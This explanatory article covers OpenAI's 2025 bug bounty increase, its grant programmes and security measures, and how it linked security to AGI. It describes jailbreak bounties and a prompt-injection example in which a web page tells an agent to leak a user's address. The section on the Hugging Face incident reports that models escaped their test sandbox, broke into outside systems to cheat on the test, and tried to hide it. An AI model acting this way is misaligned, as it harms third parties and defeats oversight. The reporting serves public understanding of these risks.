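# OpenAI's 2025 increase of its top bug bounty to $100,000

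## How bug bounties work and what OpenAI paid before 2025

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a security flaw in an organisation's systems and report it privately under set rules. OpenAI has run one since April 2023 and now calls it the Security Bug Bounty. For the first two years, it offered at most $20,000 for a single finding. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 on 26 March 2025, in a post called *Security on the path to AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI presented the larger reward as part of its preparation for such systems. The best reports can now earn up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

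How much the fivefold increase in OpenAI's top bounty matters depends a good deal on how bug bounty programmes decide what to pay for a flaw, and on what OpenAI paid before the increase.

### From flaw to payment

A company starts a bug bounty programme by publishing its scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and its rules for testing. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that OpenAI's overview was about 2,500 words long at launch and included ten rules of engagement. Hunters could test how OpenAI's services check who a user is and what that user may do, as well as payments, plug-ins that OpenAI had written, and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported that the programme excluded attacks with stolen or leaked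 login details, attacks that work by deceiving people, and flaws in dormant open-source projects.

Suppose a bug hunter opens an invoice in their own account on a web service, changes the number at the end of the address by one, and sees a stranger's invoice. The service has an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a flaw in which it never checks whether the person requesting a record is allowed to see it. According to Programmer DD's second-hand summary in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI's 2023 rules required the hunter to stop testing at that point, submit a report, and delete every copy of the stranger's data. Hunters also had to work only from their own accounts unless OpenAI explicitly permitted otherwise.

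Researchers who test a company's systems without its consent could be sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point to two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for anyone who tests in good faith and follows the rules. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others. A company can waive only its own claims, so prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, although the US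 Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that they should not charge good-faith security research.

The hunter then reports the flaw only to the company. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd, a company that also handles the payments. Someone has to reproduce the flaw and decide whether it is real and new. According to Pringle, hunters waited an average of two hours for a decision on the first day of OpenAI's programme.

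A confirmed flaw gets a severity rating, from P1 (critical) downward, and the rating largely sets the payment. Under the 2023 rules, the initial rating came from Bugcrowd's standard scale. OpenAI could then adjust the reward based on how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do, but it had to explain any downgrade in detail to the hunter. For the invoice flaw, the severity would depend largely on how easily an attacker could guess the numbers and what else the records contained. Piao and colleagues note that earlier research repeatedly found bug hunters complaining about disputes over severity, slow replies and thin feedback.

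The company then fixes the flaw and pays the hunter. OpenAI pledged to fix problems in a "timely manner" and to credit hunters by name if their report was unique and led to a change in code or configuration.

The last step is disclosure, and OpenAI's rules on it drew criticism at launch. TechTarget reported that the programme barred hunters from publishing what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, called the requirement "shortsighted". She argued that the best researchers refuse to sign away the right to speak in return for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about flaws a company chooses not to fix. The rule, as Pringle quotes it, was somewhat softer than TechTarget's description, asking for confidentiality "until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team". Programmer DD gives the usual wait as up to 90 days.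 But OpenAI still decided whether hunters could publish, so Moussouris's concern about unfixed flaws still applies.

### Why companies pay, and what a ceiling means

A security flaw exists whether or not the company runs a bounty, and whoever finds it can report it, ignore it, exploit it or sell it to someone who will. A reward makes reporting more attractive, and each early report gives the company a chance to fix the flaw before an attacker uses it. The company pays only for valid findings, not for the hours that hunters spend finding nothing. Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bounties raised the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than internal security work. But only 40% of the AI vendors in their own sample paid for reports. Another 16% ran formal programmes that accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public channel.

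The ceiling is the most a programme says it will pay for one finding. It is a poor guide to what a hunter will earn, because most flaws that people find are minor, and a flaw that merits the top reward may turn up once in several years or never. A company can multiply its ceiling by five without spending more on the reports it ordinarily receives. The higher figure may still attract skilled people who would otherwise have spent their time elsewhere, which is what companies usually hope for when they raise it.

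OpenAI's first bug bounty programme had a wide gap between its ordinary rewards and its maximum. In *Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program*, OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". TechTarget gives the range for an individual flaw as $200 to $6,500, with $20,000 as the maximum payout. The top of the ordinary range was therefore about a third of the maximum. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* adds that each category of target had its own reward tiers and that not all of them reached the full amount.

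When Pringle looked at the Bugcrowd page on 12 April 2023, after the program's first day, more than 500 people had signed up and had found 14 flaws. The average payment was $1,287.50, but most rewards were between $200 and $300, so the average overstates what a typical hunter earned. One hunter had received $6,500. If the average covers all 14 flaws, OpenAI had spent about $18,000, more than a third of it on that single report. One day is a small sample, and probably an unrepresentative one, because hunters tend to find the easiest flaws first.

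eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, or roughly nine a month over two years. This suggests that the programme was working and received valid reports steadily, but the count doesn't show how serious they were or whether anyone collected the full $20,000.

### What the programme did not pay for

OpenAI's programme paid nothing for getting ChatGPT to say forbidden things. Many people were trying to do that in April 2023, mostly with jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. The programme's Bugcrowd page, quoted by TechTarget, put "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" strictly out of scope. Programmer DD lists examples from the rules: making the model utter harmful statements, give instructions for wrongdoing or write malicious code. The one exception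 was for cases with an additional and directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope. A prompt that made ChatGPT reveal another customer's data would presumably have qualified, because the leak is a security failure however it is caused.

OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. The company asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Piao and colleagues class OpenAI as a "back channel" vendor for this practice and note that such channels offer no reward.

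This seems largely right as a point about how bounties work. An engineer can fix the invoice flaw by adding a permission check, and anyone can confirm the repair by trying the address again. A jailbreak can't be traced to a line of code in the same way. The developer can retrain the model or filter its prompts and responses, but a reworded prompt may get through the following week. A programme that paid for each successful prompt could pay hundreds of times for the same weakness. Other companies reasoned in much the same way. Piao and colleagues quote Google's policy, which rejects jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". Jailbreaking came up 11 times in the policies they examined, and only three vendors accepted it. Those numbers are small, but OpenAI was clearly not unusual in excluding jailbreaks.

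One exception was Anthropic, a rival developer, which launched a bounty for model safety problems in 2024. But it remained open only to invited researchers, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems.

Problems that bug bounties exclude can still be harmful. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while just 5% of vendors accepted reports of these problems. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions. The database relies on press coverage, which probably inflates the share of visible failures such as misinformation and misses break-ins that a company quietly repairs. This bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large mismatch.

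People who studied model behaviour also had weaker legal cover. OpenAI's safe harbour at first protected only security research, so someone who jailbroke ChatGPT to study its safeguards could not expect a reward and had no clear promise that the company would not act against them. Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, but that they knew of accounts being suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI and three other developers. In late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of their paper, OpenAI widened the safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still thought it unclear which activities the new wording protected.

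### Later bounties for model behaviour

OpenAI began paying for some jailbreaks in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged participants to get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user, to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. It chose participants by invitation and application, and required them all to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In August, it offered the same two sums in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

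This format avoids much of the difficulty that OpenAI raised in 2023. Because the questions are fixed and the main prize goes to the first success, the company does not have to rate the severity of each prompt or repeatedly pay full price for the same weakness. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, a notice of 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contests into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

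After the first contests, OpenAI announced a public programme in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* on 25 March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It invited reports of abuse and safety risks, including those that aren't security vulnerabilities. One example is prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to the test it applied in 2023.

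OpenAI's announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty does not give a reward amount. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme's rules offer up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with a clear set of recommended fixes. OpenAI keeps discretion over what it pays. The $100,000 maximum applied to the Security Bug Bounty, according to Quinn's report for the news site Digit.

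## What OpenAI changed in March 2025

On 26 March 2025, OpenAI announced a higher maximum reward of $100,000 for the best bug reports from outsiders, temporary bonuses for reporting one kind of flaw, and a wider grant programme for outside security research. It set fairly exact conditions for the bonuses but not for the $100,000 reward.

### The $100,000 ceiling

OpenAI reserved the new maximum, five times the old one, for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". "Critical" is the top severity rating, but OpenAI did not explain in the post what makes a critical finding exceptional or what it must be differentiated from. Perhaps the flaw must be unlike anything other hunters have reported, but that is a guess.

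HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* describes the programme's rules at the time but doesn't define the phrase either. It reports that OpenAI kept sole discretion over the priority and impact of any flaw, regardless of any earlier classification.

That discretion could change a reward by more than $90,000. Suppose a hunter finds a missing permission check that exposes every ChatGPT user's conversations. The flaw would clearly be critical, but the ordinary range for flaws of this type stopped at $6,500 in March 2025. OpenAI could pay an amount in that range, $100,000 if it also judged the finding "exceptional and differentiated", or something in between. Someone deciding whether to spend two months on a difficult attack would have had little basis for predicting the reward.

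The wording for the old maximum was just as loose. There is a decent case for some vagueness, because a company can't list the worst flaws in its systems in advance without already having fixed them, and a narrow definition might exclude a serious attack nobody had thought of. But a company can name the outcomes it fears most and set a reward for each, and OpenAI's announcement did not do this for outcomes such as an outsider running code on its servers or copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

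OpenAI did not give a total budget for rewards or announce a permanent increase for findings that earned less than the maximum. Going by the post alone, a researcher who reported an ordinary flaw in May 2025 would have earned the same as in February. OpenAI raised the ordinary reward ranges in November 2026.

OpenAI's $100,000 maximum was respectable by the standards of large technology companies, but others offered more. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its online services to $151,515, including a bonus for the quality of the report, and the following month it offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its Chrome browser. Microsoft had offered up to $250,000 since 2017 for flaws in Hyper-V, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server. In October 2024, Apple offered up to $1 million to anyone who could remotely run their own code, with full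 privileges, on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Among AI developers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, but for universal jailbreaks rather than ways to break into its systems.

These figures don't show that OpenAI was underpaying. A working attack on Chrome can be used against a huge number of computers until their owners install an update, and brokers pay well for such attacks. OpenAI can fix a flaw on its own servers for everyone at once, which probably makes the flaw less valuable to a buyer. Apple's offer, which was ten times as large, is the closest comparison because it also covers servers that process people's requests to an AI model. Apple also set a separate amount for each kind of attack on those servers, so hunters had a much better idea of how much a finding could earn.

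### The bonus promotion and IDOR flaws

OpenAI also promised limited-time bonus promotions for particular categories of flaw, each with its own criteria and dates. The first ran from 26 March to 30 April 2025. According to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*, it covered IDORs, the kind of flaw in the invoice example, rated P1, P2 or P3 for severity. OpenAI doubled both ends of the reward range, from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000.

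When a customer opens an invoice, their browser sends the server the invoice number and a token that proves who is logged in. The server should check that the token is genuine and that the invoice belongs to this customer. A server with an IDOR makes only the first check, so an attacker logged in to their own account can open other customers' invoices without stealing a password or breaking any encryption.

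A hunter can test for this without seeing anyone else's data. They open two accounts of their own, create an invoice in the first, and request it by number while logged in to the second. If the invoice appears, they have proved the flaw exists. This method also satisfies OpenAI's rule that hunters work from their own accounts.

If the invoice numbers run in sequence, an attacker can use a short script to request a million invoices overnight. Many services instead use long random identifiers, which are impractical to guess, but the check is still missing, and an attacker may get valid identifiers from shared links or another flaw. Some IDORs let an attacker change or delete records as well as read them.

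For a service like ChatGPT, the record could be a conversation. People ask chatbots about their health and marriages, and they paste in contracts and unreleased code. OpenAI had more than 400 million weekly users when it announced the promotion, so a missing permission check could expose a great deal of private information. The harm would also be hard to undo, since a conversation that a stranger has read can't be cancelled like a stolen card number.

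OpenAI did not explain in the post why it began with this kind of flaw. One plausible reason is that conventional scanning software is bad at finding IDORs. A scanner can detect that a server returned an invoice, but it usually can't determine who was allowed to read it. A person who sets up two test accounts knows which invoices belong to each, and can check whether one account can open the other's.

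The promotion added a modest $200 to $6,500 per report, and only for reports of one type over about five weeks. It still probably made a difference to more hunters than the new ceiling did, because an ordinary medium-severity IDOR qualified and hunters could tell beforehand that it would. But any temporary bonus may only change when people report flaws. A hunter who expects another promotion has a reason to delay reporting a flaw until it starts, which leaves users exposed in the meantime.

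OpenAI returned to temporary bonuses in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the company planned short campaigns with their own bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. This seems sensible, as new code has had the least scrutiny.

### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program funds proposals for research that might help anyone defend their systems, while its bounties reward people who find flaws in OpenAI's own. BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* dates the grant program's launch to June 2023. OpenAI started with a $1 million fund, which it planned to award in $10,000 increments as cash, credits for using its models, or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical tools and would not consider projects on offensive security. Its suggested projects included patching flaws automatically, helping developers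 move old code into safer programming languages, and building honeypots, which are decoy systems that trap or mislead attackers.

OpenAI had reviewed more than a thousand applications by March 2025 and funded 28 projects, or less than 3%. If those projects had split the original fund equally, each would have received about $36,000. That could pay for a few months of a researcher's time or many model queries, but it wouldn't support a laboratory for long.

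About a year into the programme, OpenAI had received over 600 applications and named eight of the grant recipients. OpenAI lists David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, as a recipient for its work on defences against prompt injection. BetaKit reports that CoGuard, a software company, used its grant to study whether OpenAI's models could help with misconfiguration, which is when sound software is set up unsafely. Groups at Dartmouth College, Boston University and MIT also received funding.

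OpenAI wrote in the 2025 post that the grants had given it "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defences, but it didn't identify any paper, tool or repaired flaw that had come out of the 28 projects. Without such examples, readers can't judge whether expanding the programme was justified. Their absence is not much evidence of failure, though, because academic work on security often takes years to produce results.

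OpenAI invited new proposals in five priority areas:

- Software patching: using AI to find flaws in code and repair them.
- Model privacy: making it harder to extract private training data from a model.
- Detection and response: catching advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and often state-backed intruders who stay hidden in a network for months.
- Security integration: making AI work more accurately and reliably with existing security tools.
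- Agentic security: protecting AI agents from sophisticated attacks.

Patching and detection were already among the suggestions in 2023. Model privacy and agentic security are about defending the AI system itself, whereas the original programme was mostly about using AI to defend other software. This focus was not entirely new, since OpenAI had already funded the Berkeley work on prompt injection.

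The other new element was the microgrant, a small award of API credits for building a quick prototype. OpenAI did not say how large the awards would be. A microgrant suits someone who wants to find out within a week or two whether an idea is worth pursuing. It is less useful to someone who mainly needs funding for their own time, or who needs to test another company's models. In its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, OpenAI tells applicants that a small, well-executed project tends to have more impact than a big one "spread thin", and it asks for data on where current models fall short.

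### Support for defenders in 2026

OpenAI later moved away from this preference for small projects. In February 2026, it committed $10 million in API credits through the grant programme, ten times the original fund. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) asks for teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, quotes a note from OpenAI describing the new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models".

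The first recipients fit that description, as all four are established security companies rather than academics with an early idea. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of third-party components that developers build into their programs, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which combine AI models with human experts to find flaws.

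OpenAI's reason, which it gave in February, was that the models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone on complex tasks for hours or days. If a model can already find serious flaws, getting it to people who can fix them may well do more good than another exploratory study. The drawback is that unusual research, including research critical of OpenAI's models, has less of a place in a programme built around deploying those models.

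OpenAI made its largest commitment on 3 September 2026, through an initiative called Daybreak. Coker (2026) explains in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* that Daybreak gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's most advanced models and its coding assistant, Codex, for security work. OpenAI launched it in May 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work.

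OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidised access within six months. It gives priority to American organisations that run essential services with little money for security, such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks. Nonprofits and volunteer maintainers of open-source software can also apply, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding. About a week later, OpenAI offered every verified government body access to Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price.

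The $1 billion is nominally a thousand times the 2023 fund, but most of it appears to be a discount on OpenAI's own product, whereas the first fund could pay researchers in cash. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it values the discount. If it counts the full commercial price, its cost is probably well below $1 billion. Some recipients will presumably also become paying customers when the discount ends.

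OpenAI had reasons to want good publicity, too. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, notes that one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI was also preparing to go public.

The help is still useful to a water utility with a tiny security team. After attacks on American water systems earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI says their staff used it to check code and system settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, without interrupting water service.

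## How the post tied security to AGI

OpenAI spread its reasons for linking security to AGI across the March 2025 post. In order, the argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI's models are advancing rapidly.
2. As AGI gets closer, the people attacking OpenAI will become more "tenacious, numerous and persistent".
3. More than 400 million weekly users rely on OpenAI to protect what they entrust to it.
4. So OpenAI's responsibility to secure its systems, its intellectual property and its users' data grows in proportion to what its models can do.

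OpenAI offered little evidence for the first two claims. It wrote that its technology had advanced over the previous six months and that its models had "industry leading scores" for finding and patching flaws in code, but it didn't name a benchmark or give a score. The only attack on OpenAI that it mentioned was a recent spear-phishing campaign, in which someone sent its employees deceptive messages. The campaign shows that OpenAI had determined attackers in 2025, but not that attacks increase as models improve.

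There are two decent reasons to expect that they will, though OpenAI stated neither in the post. A better model is more valuable to steal, and it can also help people carry out attacks. OpenAI's 2026 page *The defender's window is closing* focuses on the danger from attackers using AI agents built on models that anyone can download. But such agents threaten hospitals and banks as much as AI companies.

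Having so many users gives OpenAI a duty to protect them, but that duty has little to do with AGI. An email provider with 400 million users should protect their messages even if its software never improves. A missing permission check in ChatGPT is an ordinary flaw of this kind, which bounty hunters are good at finding. To tie security to AGI, OpenAI needed to explain what an attacker could do with a very capable model and why that would be worse than a leak of customer data. The post mentioned "intellectual property" but did not discuss the theft of a model's weights.

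### Security as a condition of control

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had made much of the same argument the year before in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They argued that protecting models from theft and misuse will become more important as the models become more capable. Stolen weights, they wrote, would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work and the ability to exploit them.

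Suppose a company builds a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company can refuse to release it, or filter requests, keep logs and ban suspicious users. These measures work because people can reach the model only through the company's servers. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing. The company can't see what they do with the copy or take it back.

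This is a good reason to treat security as part of preparing for AGI. If a company's model weights are stolen, it has little control over who uses the model, however carefully it trained the model or planned its release. But that doesn't mean a bounty is an effective way to protect weights.

### The other measures in the post

The bounty was one of nine areas of work that OpenAI described. The others were the grants, research on open-source software, hiring, and five measures to defend OpenAI or its products.

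OpenAI wrote that it used AI agents alongside conventional tools to help its security staff detect and respond to attacks. It gave no figures for how many attacks the agents caught or how often they raised false alarms. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company was increasingly connecting detections to limited automatic responses, with people still responsible for the most important decisions.

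The security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. A bounty hunter usually starts from outside and has to stop after showing that a flaw exists. A firm under contract can start from inside, such as from an employee's laptop, and find out how far an intruder would get before anyone noticed. Simulated attacks are therefore probably a better test of whether OpenAI could catch a skilled intruder, but OpenAI didn't report any results.

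OpenAI also said it shared information about attackers' methods with other AI labs. People who fail to trick one lab's staff may well try the same thing on another's, so a warning is useful and takes little effort. Outsiders cannot check how much the labs tell each other. In a 2026 open letter, OpenAI urged organisations to share tools and verified fixes as well.

Another measure was protecting AI agents against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger. The model receives both the request and the page as text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. OpenAI said it was training its models to resist such attacks, strengthening the underlying systems and monitoring what agents did.

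Prompt injection remained a problem in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and considered the result its most robust model yet. But GPT-Red was weak at long back-and-forth attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and human testers kept finding attacks it missed.

The last of the five measures concerned Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres with partners. OpenAI promised "zero-trust" designs, which check every request even if it comes from inside the network, along with hardware security features, physical access controls and checks on suppliers. This is the part of the post most relevant to stolen weights, because data centres hold the weights while a model is training or answering users. It is also among the least specific, because OpenAI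 named types of protection without naming any attacker they should be able to stop.

### Risks a bounty cannot reach

Even a much larger bounty would do little to reduce some of the most serious risks to an AI company, such as an employee misusing legitimate access. Bounty hunters look for flaws in systems they can reach from outside, and an employee may not need a flaw to misuse access they already have.

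In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, but they describe a clear example of conduct a bug bounty would miss. Reuters' sources also said that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the main repository doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories.

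A bounty can help a little against foreign intelligence services, since each flaw OpenAI fixes is one fewer for them to use. But a service that finds a way to copy a leading model's weights is unlikely to report it for $100,000. It can also recruit an employee or tamper with hardware instead of looking for software flaws. OpenAI has reportedly hired people from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers probably know more about these methods than most bug hunters do.

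OpenAI also wrote that it was monitoring its AI agents for "unintended or harmful behaviors", but only in part of a sentence. Nearly everything else in the post is about human attackers.

### What OpenAI left unspecified

OpenAI wrote that its responsibility for security "grows proportionally" with its models' capabilities, but it didn't give readers a way to measure both and tell whether security was keeping up. It set no security target, no deadline, and no capability level at which a model would require stronger protection.

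A suitable scale already existed in the RAND report. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defined five security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the first level (SL1) as enough to stop amateurs and SL3 as roughly what a company needs against criminal syndicates or insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, says a system at SL5 could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers.

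The same speaker guessed informally that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that the labs don't publish their levels. If the guess is even roughly right, the labs were far from being able to keep out a determined state.

OpenAI may have had good reason not to publish its current security level, since doing so could help attackers decide whether to try. A target such as "SL4 by the end of 2026" would have revealed much less, and people could have held the company to it.

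The post also served OpenAI's interests in recruitment and reputation. OpenAI invited security engineers to apply for jobs and called security a "deep-rooted commitment". But according to AsiaOne, people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations.

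These critics were anonymous and may not be typical of OpenAI's staff. But Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. So it seems wise to discount OpenAI's description of its own commitment, though the argument that more capable models need better protection doesn't depend on that description.

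### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI connected security to capability much more directly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published 20 days after the post. The framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical.

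If tests show that a new model can attack a reasonably well-defended company from start to finish without human help, the model has reached High for cybersecurity. OpenAI must then have a specified set of security controls in place. It must also add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

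The framework lists 16 kinds of security control for High models, including strict limits on access, multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. Bug bounties get one sentence, under adversarial testing, which seems about right.

The framework also has gaps. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The High controls mostly describe good practice, so a company could follow all 16 without knowing whether it could stop a particular state's intelligence service. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, although the board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions. Still, unlike the March post, the framework sets out what has to happen when a model reaches a given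 capability.

OpenAI could have cited such a policy in its March post. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, it had already promised to tailor its security to models with high or critical risk "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning to stop anyone copying them out of its systems. Even one sentence about this promise would have made the post's argument about AGI more concrete.

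### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to the models' attempts to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. No one had directed them to do it. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data, but called it a "warning shot".

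The incident supports OpenAI's claim that more capable models require better security. But OpenAI had warned in the post about "adversaries" outside the company, and this threat came from models it had built and was running itself. Outside bug hunters had no legitimate access to the research systems involved, so a larger bounty would probably have made no difference.

OpenAI had come much closer to foreseeing the problem in its *Preparedness Framework*, which warned that models able to get around isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and limit every other risk. It also listed restricted internet access and automated monitoring among the possible safeguards. But OpenAI didn't apply the protections from its public products to the July tests, partly because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It also didn't run its system for monitoring models' written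 reasoning during those tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

In late May, before the incident, one OpenAI team saw a model with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Months before the incident, two employees had told executives that the newest models were not appropriately monitored during tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI's written policy and its employees' warnings were not enough when security conflicted with the schedule.

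In its first account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that the main lesson was that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". The March 2025 post had reached almost the same conclusion 16 months earlier, but this time OpenAI attached some specific requirements. It paused some training, tightened the isolation of its research systems and made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These rules are far more precise than anything in the March 2025 post, though outsiders may struggle to check whether OpenAI follows them.

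### The Defense Factory and the Cathedral sprint

OpenAI also declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws across over 100 service areas. This sprint grew into a continuous process that OpenAI calls the Defense Factory, in which AI agents do much of the work. The company says the agents map its systems, look for flaws and try to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the affected software. They then identify the team responsible and write a patch. People review the consequential changes and check that deployed fixes work.

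OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of the sprint. Its bounty programme had rewarded 209 submissions of all kinds in its first two years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had gathered existing reports into a backlog and may have known about some of the 53 for a while. But they suggest that a company can find a lot by having many people with full access search its own code, instead of waiting for outsiders to report flaws.

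The other results are promising but incomplete. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, and OpenAI reversed 0.53% of fixes. It also found that some patches its engineers had accepted were not yet running on all its systems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* cautions beside its weekly totals that a fix recorded as complete may not have been deployed and independently verified.

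OpenAI also uses the Defense Factory to promote its products. It advises other organisations to build their own and to apply for its cyber models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it'd be a shame if something were to happen* likened this kind of advice to a protection racket in its headline, given that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face. The joke is fair, though the methods could still be useful to a company that uses another developer's models.

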